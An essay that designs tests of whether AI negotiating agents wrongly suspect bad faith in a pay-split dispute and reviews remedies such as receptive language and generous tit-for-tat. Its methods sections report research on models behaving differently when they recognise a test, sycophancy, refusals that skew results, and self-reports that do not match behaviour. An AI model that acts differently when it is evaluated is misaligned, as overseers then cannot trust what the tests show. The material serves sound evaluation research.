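| Ben's reason for claiming 60 | Each worked 60 hours | Ana worked 80, Ben 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by the hour | Same rule, no conflict | His rule doesn't support his claim |
| Equal shares | Different rules, no conflict | Different rules, conflict over 20 |

The claim and the payoffs are the same in all four cases. The bottom right is the original dispute. If the agent is just as suspicious in the bottom left, it distrusts the other rule even when the rule costs Ana nothing. In the top right, Ben's own principle would give him 40, so an agent that sees nothing odd there probably isn't following the argument. (An agent that favours equal shares would negotiate for Ben instead, against an Ana who claims 80.)

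### Measuring judgments and actions

The 12 statements about motives that Wu and Shi used don't cover whether a person believes what he says. The test needs statements that do, such as "Ben believes equal shares are fair", "Ben's view would be different if he had worked more hours" and "Ben is using partnership as a pretext". The second statement is about bias, and the third is about bad faith.

Because statements like these suggest explanations to the agent, another copy that hasn't seen them should explain Ben's claim in its own words. If another language model then sorts the explanations, people should check at least a sample of the sorting, because they may judge the explanations differently. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports that on one trait, roughly how well a model adapts to the user, models' descriptions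 of themselves correlated 0.53 with other language models' ratings of their behaviour but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Contreras considers this suggestive rather than established.

To measure retaliation, the experimenters can let the agent pay 5 of Ana's money to take 15 away from Ben, after the division is final and without Ben ever finding out. Ana gains nothing from this, so it is hard to explain as a bargaining tactic. But the agent might do it only because Ben gets more per hour. To check, the experimenters can add a version where a random draw awards Ben the 60, as in Blount's ultimatum experiment. If the agent takes money from him just as often in that version, his motives aren't the reason.

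*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models rejected low ultimatum offers unless told to act as pure maximisers. An agent told to earn as much as possible for Ana may therefore never punish Ben, even if it believes he acted in bad faith. The experimenters should run the test with and without that instruction.

In another set of runs, the agent decides whether to do a second project with Ben. Refusing might be ordinary caution, so it shouldn't count as punishment.

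It would also help to ask the agent how many out of 100 honest people would ask for equal shares after working 40 hours to a partner's 80. Ana mistakenly thought that only five would.

### Keeping the measures apart

These questions are best asked in separate conversations, even though a single conversation would be more efficient, because the answers would affect each other. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 open models by fixing a model's answer to one yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asking it a different question about chess. Changing the first answer shifted the second, although the model was not asked to be consistent. Similarly, an agent that has just called Ben insincere might punish him because of that answer.

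In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for a specific task and then gave them the task. When both steps took place in a single conversation, the answers correlated 0.40 with behaviour on tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (going along with other people's opinions). That is about as well as people's intentions predict what they do. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models still showed a reliable positive correlation. The correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. The researchers recommend using separate conversations to predict how a model will behave in use.

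The drawback is that the experimenters then can't match each punishment to a rating from the same copy. They would have to write many versions of the dispute and check whether the agent punishes more in the versions where other copies rate Ben as less sincere.

### Testing whether suspicion causes punishment

Even if it does, something else about those versions might explain both. To test for cause, the experimenters change what the agent believes about Ben's motive and keep the hours, the claim and the payoffs the same. For example, the agent reads a message from Ben to a friend. In one version, he writes that partners should always share equally, whoever does more. In another, he writes that Ana deserves more but that talk of partnership might sway her. In a third, he only arranges to meet for lunch. Wu and Shi's study included a similarly uninformative sentence, which said that the whistleblower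 had acted on a Tuesday afternoon.

If agents punish the second Ben more than the first, their belief about his motive caused the difference. But they may be punishing him for being unpleasant rather than for pretending. A fourth message could show him behaving badly in an unrelated way, such as boasting that he returned a borrowed car with an empty tank. If that raises punishment just as much, the agents aren't responding to pretence in particular.

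With an open model, the experimenters could instead alter its activations directly. This is less suitable here because Wu and Shi found that altering one hostile motive also changed the other.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The false accusation rate alone can't show whether an agent judges sincerity well, because an agent that never accuses anyone has a rate of zero. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that affect the rate. Sensitivity is how well the agent tells opportunists from sincere partners, and the threshold is how much suspicion it needs before it accuses.

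In the standard model, each partner arouses some amount of suspicion. The amounts for sincere partners follow a normal distribution, and those for opportunists follow the same distribution shifted upwards. The agent accuses everyone above its threshold. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(share of opportunists accused) − z(share of sincere partners accused)

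Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. That position is 0.52 for 70% and −0.52 for 30%, so an agent with those two rates has a d′ of about 1.05. The table compares this agent with two others, each facing 100 partners, 20 of whom are opportunists.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists accused | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Sincere partners accused | 30% | 10% | 0% |
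| d′ | 1.05 | 1.03 | None measurable |
| Threshold above the sincere average | 0.52 | 1.28 | Never reached |
| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| False accusations | 24 of 38 | 8 of 16 | None |

Agents A and B distinguish sincere partners from insincere ones about equally well, but A accuses more readily. Nearly two-thirds of A's accusations are false, compared with half of B's. Agent C is charitable, but its verdicts reveal little about which partners are sincere. Overall accuracy is a poor score for this test because C gets as many verdicts right as B does just because most partners are sincere.

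If the agent rates its suspicion on a scale, the experimenters don't need a threshold. They can calculate how often a randomly chosen opportunist gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen sincere partner, which statisticians call the AUROC. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and in the standard model it would be about 0.77 for both A and B.

The most important comparison for naive realism is between partners who share the agent's rule and partners who don't. Suppose an agent behaves like B with the first group and like A with the second. Its d′ has hardly changed, but it now accuses three times as many sincere people. Ana's mistake would produce this pattern, because an agent that underestimates how many honest people favour equal shares becomes more suspicious of everyone who claims to favour them, whether sincere or bluffing. Comparing d′ would therefore miss the mistake,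 but comparing false accusation rates would reveal it. The agent's answer to the question about 100 honest people then helps explain the rise. A very low answer points to Ana's mistake, while a realistic one suggests that the agent has become quicker to accuse for some other reason.

If the false accusation rate rose from 10% to 30% while the agent still caught 40% of opportunists, d′ would fall to 0.27. The agent would have lost most of its ability to distinguish people who hold a different principle from opportunists.

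### How the results could mislead

An agent may give polite ratings that have little to do with how it behaves. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks. Only about 24% of the links tested were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from research on people, when chance would give 50%. To check whether the problem was using questionnaires written for people, Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers. Across 25 models, the answers still correlated only 0.09 on average with how people rated the models' behaviour. Both studies asked models about themselves rather than about a partner, so the gap may be smaller for judgments of Ben.

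A model may also act out a familiar experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which everyone else in the room gives the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the task had no label, but conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. Naming it barely changed the answers of two Llama models. Bose acknowledges that the name may have worked as an instruction.

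The prompt for Ana's agent should therefore avoid terms like "ultimatum game" and "bad faith" until the agent has given its own explanation. Changing the story would also help, because psychologists have published problems about dividing pay by hours since at least 1979, and a model may have learned the expected answers. A story about two divers who split a salvage fee by the number of air tanks each used would pose the same problem in a less familiar form.

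An agent may recognise a test even if it isn't labelled as one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. An agent that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might punish Ben freely because no real person gets hurt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test.

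The experimenters can at least check whether the agent's rate of false accusations changes when a dispute looks like a test. They can ask a separate copy of the model how much each dispute looks like a test, then compare the rates for the most and least test-like disputes. They would have to choose the questions they ask the copy separately for each model, because Li and colleagues found that questions that work well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

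Wording is another source of error. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios, and the models' rankings in the two formats were barely correlated (−0.07 on average). The test should include both "Is Ben pretending?" and "Does Ben mean what he says?", because an agent that tends to say yes will look suspicious if asked only the first and trusting if asked only the second.

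A persona can outweigh every other influence on a model's behaviour. In one of Bose's experiments, another agent either did or didn't do the model a favour before making a burdensome request. A model described as warm and cooperative always agreed, and one described as sceptical and independent almost never did, with or without the favour. If the prompt describes Ana's agent as a tough negotiator, its accusations may be due more to that description than to anything Ben did. Companies do give their agents such descriptions, so it makes sense to test the agent both with the one it will have in use and with none.

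Some agents may refuse to judge Ben. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups, the model refused in up to 24% of trials when it had no persona, but in under 5% when it had one. If an agent refuses mostly when the evidence against Ben is strong, its remaining answers will look too charitable. Refusals are also easy to miss. Bose's software at first recorded them as formatting errors because they contained curly apostrophes.

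### What a human comparison group adds

If an agent accuses 30% of sincere partners of bad faith, that rate is hard to judge without a benchmark. Giving people the same dispute and the same options would provide one.

People may be more tolerant than Ana. In Bediou and colleagues' ultimatum game, responders generally accepted both equal and proportional offers and rejected only those that were unfair by both standards. If the same holds here, few people would pay to punish Ben for claiming 60. The experimenters should also include a version in which Ben claims 100, to check that people and agents are willing to punish at all.

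The human and model groups won't be fully comparable. People should play for real money, whereas a model loses nothing when it spends Ana's 5. Nor can 200 runs of one model be treated as a sample of 200 different people. Bose ran into this problem when he tried to measure the false consensus effect in a model. He compared its estimates of how many others agreed with it to the answers its own copies gave. The copies agreed with each other so often that the model seemed to underestimate agreement, whereas people overestimate it. He considers this an artefact and recommends using an outside reference group.

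The question about 100 honest people needs such a group too. The experimenters can run the survey of outsiders suggested earlier for Ana. If half of the outsiders call equal shares fair, an agent that answers five has guessed 45 too low.

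## What prevents accusations and limits retaliation

The experimenters could tell an agent that guessed 45 too low what the outsiders had answered. If the agent believed them, its estimate of the probability that Ben is acting in bad faith should fall from 82% to 31%, without any appeal to its kindness. Nobody seems to have tried this in a dispute like Ana and Ben's. Researchers have tried other remedies, mostly on people. Some change how people see their own case or their opponent, and others limit the damage once a quarrel has started.

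### Looking for weaknesses in one's own case

Warning the disputants in the motorcycle case about self-serving bias had no effect, but a short writing exercise helped them settle. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues told 23 pairs that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling, and had each person list those weaknesses. Only one of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who didn't do the exercise. Legal costs averaged $13,478 with the exercise and $27,308 without it, and the two sides' guesses about the judge's award differed by $4,676 instead of $21,783.

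Ana's list might say that she and Ben went into the project as partners, or that an hour of his work may have been worth more than an hour of hers. Writing it could make her less sure of her claim to 80. It could also show her how an honest person might arrive at 60, which would correct her belief that only 5% of sincere partners would claim equal shares. The second benefit is a guess, because the researchers measured predictions and settlements, not what the disputants thought of each other's honesty.

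### Teaching people about naive realism

Waytz and his colleagues found the same asymmetry among Israelis and Palestinians as among American party supporters, with each side attributing more hatred to the other than to itself. Teaching people about naive realism has had some success in this much more bitter dispute. *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts* (Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with Jewish citizens of Israel and one with Palestinian citizens of Israel. Some participants read a description of naive realism that didn't mention the conflict, and the rest read a neutral text, according to Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin in *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?* Among hawkish participants, those who read about naive realism reported more openness to the other side's account of the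 conflict than those who read the neutral text. The description had no such effect on doves.

The third experiment suggests a reason. After reading about the bias, hawks were better than doves at recognising it in themselves. They also had more of it to correct, since they started out more resistant to the other side's account. But doves may also have had less room to become more open.

This result need not contradict the failed warnings about one's own bias, because the experiments measured different things. The warnings were meant to change people's judgments of their own case, whereas Nasie and colleagues measured how open people said they were to someone else's. Ana might read about naive realism, listen to Ben more patiently and still think 80 is fair. Claiming to be open is also easy, particularly after reading about a bias that makes people closed-minded.

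No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later study, *The Informative Process Model as a New Intervention for Attitude Change* (Rosler, Sharvit and colleagues, 2022), showed Israeli Jews short videos about how societies in long conflicts come to believe in the justice of their own cause and deny the other side's legitimacy. The videos presented this as normal but harmful, and gave examples of similar conflicts that had ended peacefully. In two experiments, the videos led people to think the message over. People who did so were more likely to accept it, and those who accepted it were more likely to support negotiations. These results are encouraging for this kind of teaching, but the videos weren't about naive realism, and the links between thinking the message over, accepting it and supporting negotiations are correlations.

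### Showing receptiveness to the other side

Ana could also change how she writes to Ben. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, used a machine-learning algorithm to find language that makes people seem willing to engage with opposing views. Receptive writers acknowledge the other person's point, hedge their claims, mention areas of agreement and avoid words like "don't" and "can't". Ana might still ask for more than 60, but write, "I see your point that we went into this as partners. I think the extra hours should perhaps count for something too."

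Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. This is a correlation, but in an experiment from the same paper, people who followed a "receptiveness recipe" seemed more desirable as future collaborators. People may need the recipe because they judge their own tone badly. Among government executives discussing policy, ratings of their receptiveness by an algorithm and by their partners predicted who seemed a good teammate, but their own ratings did not.

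Francesca Gino co-wrote the paper, and Many Co-Authors, an online project, has asked all 143 of her co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from. The inquiry isn't evidence of a problem with this paper, but it makes later experiments with new data more valuable. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* reports two large ones. American liberals and conservatives wrote replies to a political opponent, about half of them after brief training in receptive language. Readers from the opposing side, who didn't know about the training, rated how trustworthy, reasonable and likeable the writers were and whether they would want to interact with them. On a five-point scale, trained writers averaged 3.07 and untrained writers 2.52. In a replication with 1,787 readers, the difference was nearly the same, with averages of 3.28 and 2.74.

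In the first of these experiments, readers also wrote back, and those who had received receptive messages replied more receptively. The shift in their language was about a seventh as large as the shift that training had produced in the writers' language. Readers' opinions of the writer's whole political side barely improved (2.25 against 2.17), so Ben might come to trust Ana without thinking better of people who favour pay by the hour.

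The technique also seems to work in conversation. In Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023), *Beyond persuasion*, supporters of COVID-19 vaccines discussed them with hesitant people, in writing and in 15-minute live conversations. Supporters trained in receptiveness seemed more reasonable and trustworthy than untrained supporters, and were just as persuasive as those told to be as persuasive as possible. The trained supporters also thought better of the people they were talking to.

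Receptiveness won't necessarily settle the dispute. In *Listen for a change*, a field experiment, trained canvassers talked with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration in video calls of about ten minutes. Aharon (2025) reports in *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* that good listening made people less defensive and improved their view of the canvasser, but didn't make the canvasser more persuasive. Hearing a personal story changed people's attitudes whether or not the canvasser listened well. Ana could therefore convince Ben that she isn't a bully and still be 20 apart from him.

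### Showing sincerity

Another limit of receptive language is that people can learn to use it insincerely. The trained writers used it because researchers taught them to and offered $50 prizes for the most receptive messages, yet readers still trusted them more.

The same is true if Ben just assures Ana that he means what he says. Out of 100 partners, 58 claim equal shares, and 18 of those 58 are bluffing. If all 58 give this assurance, the probability of bad faith stays at 18/58, or 31%. If two of the bluffers are too ashamed to lie outright, it falls to 16/56, or 29%.

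An action is better evidence of sincerity if sincere people are more willing to take it than bluffers are. For example, Ben could keep to equal shares on a job where he worked more. This would cost him 20 if he were bluffing, but if he were sincere, he would think that money was never his.

The earlier calculation assumed that only one bluffer in ten would make this sacrifice, but that depends on what the bluffer hopes to gain. If his reputation will earn him 20 on one later job, he has no reason to give up 20 now. If it will earn him 20 on each of ten later jobs, he gives up 20 to gain 200. If half of the bluffers made the sacrifice, nine bluffers and 24 sincere partners would have kept to equal shares, and the probability of bad faith would be 27% instead of 7%. The same sacrifice is therefore much weaker evidence of good faith when the partners expect to work together for a long time.

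Ben can also state his rule before anyone knows who will do more of the work. If he is equally likely to work 80 hours or 40, proportional shares would give him 80 or 40, for an average of 60, the same as equal shares. A bluffer who cares only about his average pay therefore has no reason to prefer either rule. Suppose that bluffers and partners whose sincere views depend on their hours all choose at random. Nine of the 18 bluffers and 32 of the 40 sincere partners would then name equal shares in advance, so the probability of bad faith among those who did would be 9/41, or 22%.

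That is only a modest improvement on 31%, and it would be even smaller if bluffers disliked risk, because equal shares guarantee 60. The statement is more useful if it binds both of them. Ana then doesn't need to know whether Ben believes in the rule, because he can't switch to another one when it suits him.

### Forgiving some defections

If Ana has already concluded that Ben is cheating her, she can still limit how often she retaliates. The standard strategy of this kind is generous tit-for-tat. It cooperates after its partner cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with probability *g*:

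*g* = the smaller of 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)

Here *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, and *S* for cooperating against a defector. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first expression is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the second is 2/4 = 1/2. The strategy therefore forgives one defection in three.

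Each expression rules out a way of exploiting the strategy. A partner who defects once and then cooperates gains 2 immediately, but loses 3 in the next round if the strategy retaliates. Retaliating at least two times in three makes this unprofitable. A partner who always defects earns 5 whenever the strategy forgives and 1 whenever it doesn't. This averages more than the 3 earned from mutual cooperation only if the strategy forgives more than half the time.

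Generous tit-for-tat limits the retaliation that follows an accidental defection. If two players use ordinary tit-for-tat and one defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If both are generous, each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, so one accident leads to two retaliations on average (2/3 + 4/9 + … = 2) before they go back to cooperating.

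A fairness dispute doesn't die down this way, because Ben didn't claim 60 by mistake and will claim it again. Suppose Ana uses the strategy over ten projects and counts every claim of 60 as a defection. She cooperates on the first project and retaliates on an average of six of the other nine. If Ben uses the same strategy and counts her claims of 80 as defections, they both forgive on the same project only once in those nine, on average. Forgiving more often would help, but if Ana always forgives, she has in effect adopted Ben's rule. They will keep misreading each other until they agree on a rule.

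### Agreeing on a procedure

Ana and Ben could settle on a procedure without agreeing about what is fair. For example, they could use proportional shares on five of their ten projects and equal shares on the other five. If the hours are the same each time, Ana gets 700 in total and Ben gets 500, whatever his motives are. If Ben agrees to this, Ana does better than by insisting on 80 for the first project, which would earn her about 621 on average. For a single project, they could toss a coin to choose the rule.

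Splitting the difference between their claims would be riskier because it rewards exaggeration. If Ana claimed 100 instead of 80 and Ben still wanted an equal split of 60 each, the midpoint would give her 80. So they should choose only between rules that each of them stated before knowing their hours.

Disputants could also ask a mediator to help them agree, or let an arbitrator decide. A neutral decision-maker doesn't have to judge anyone's motives, but having one available doesn't guarantee a settlement, because each side may expect to win, as the disputants in the motorcycle case tended to. Babcock and colleagues think it would take many defeats to convince people that their own judgment was at fault and not the judge's.

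### What researchers have tried on AI agents

Most of the evidence on AI agents concerns their responses to defection. GPT-4 forgave a single defection sooner when researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Norm-adaptive policies, which check whether the other player is following a different norm before punishing, helped simple learning agents, although rigid partners could exploit them. Apologies between language-model agents did not reliably predict whether they would cooperate.

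No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI agents in a fairness dispute accuse each other less when they list weaknesses in their own positions, learn about naive realism, use receptive language or make sacrifices to show sincerity. Some of these steps would be easy to add to an agent's instructions, but they might change only what it writes. A language model can also produce receptive phrases effortlessly, so another agent has little reason to treat them as evidence of sincerity.

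Ben can't forget that he worked 40 hours, but a developer can ask a fresh copy of Ben's AI agent which rule it favours without telling it whom it represents. If Ana's side could question that copy, its answer would be better evidence of impartiality than an assurance from the agent negotiating for Ben. It wouldn't be proof, because the developer could have trained the agent to favour whichever rule usually pays its clients more.

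### Whether charity invites exploitation

Whether people take advantage of someone charitable depends on what that person gives away. Someone who uses receptive language gives away no money, and in the political experiments readers didn't respond to it by arguing more forcefully. But no money was at stake in those experiments, so they can't show whether Ben would ask for more after a friendly email.

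Ana may also lose her friends' approval by being receptive. According to Stanford GSB's *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation*, people admired members of their own political party for engaging with opposing views that came from within the party, but disapproved when the same views came from a member of the other party. Union members could likewise disapprove of a negotiator who listens carefully to management.

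The objection is strongest when charity means giving in. If Ana accepts 60 on every project because Ben might be sincere, she loses 20 each time if he is bluffing. Alternating between the two rules halves that loss. If they committed to one rule before they knew their hours, a bluffer couldn't pick the one that pays him more.
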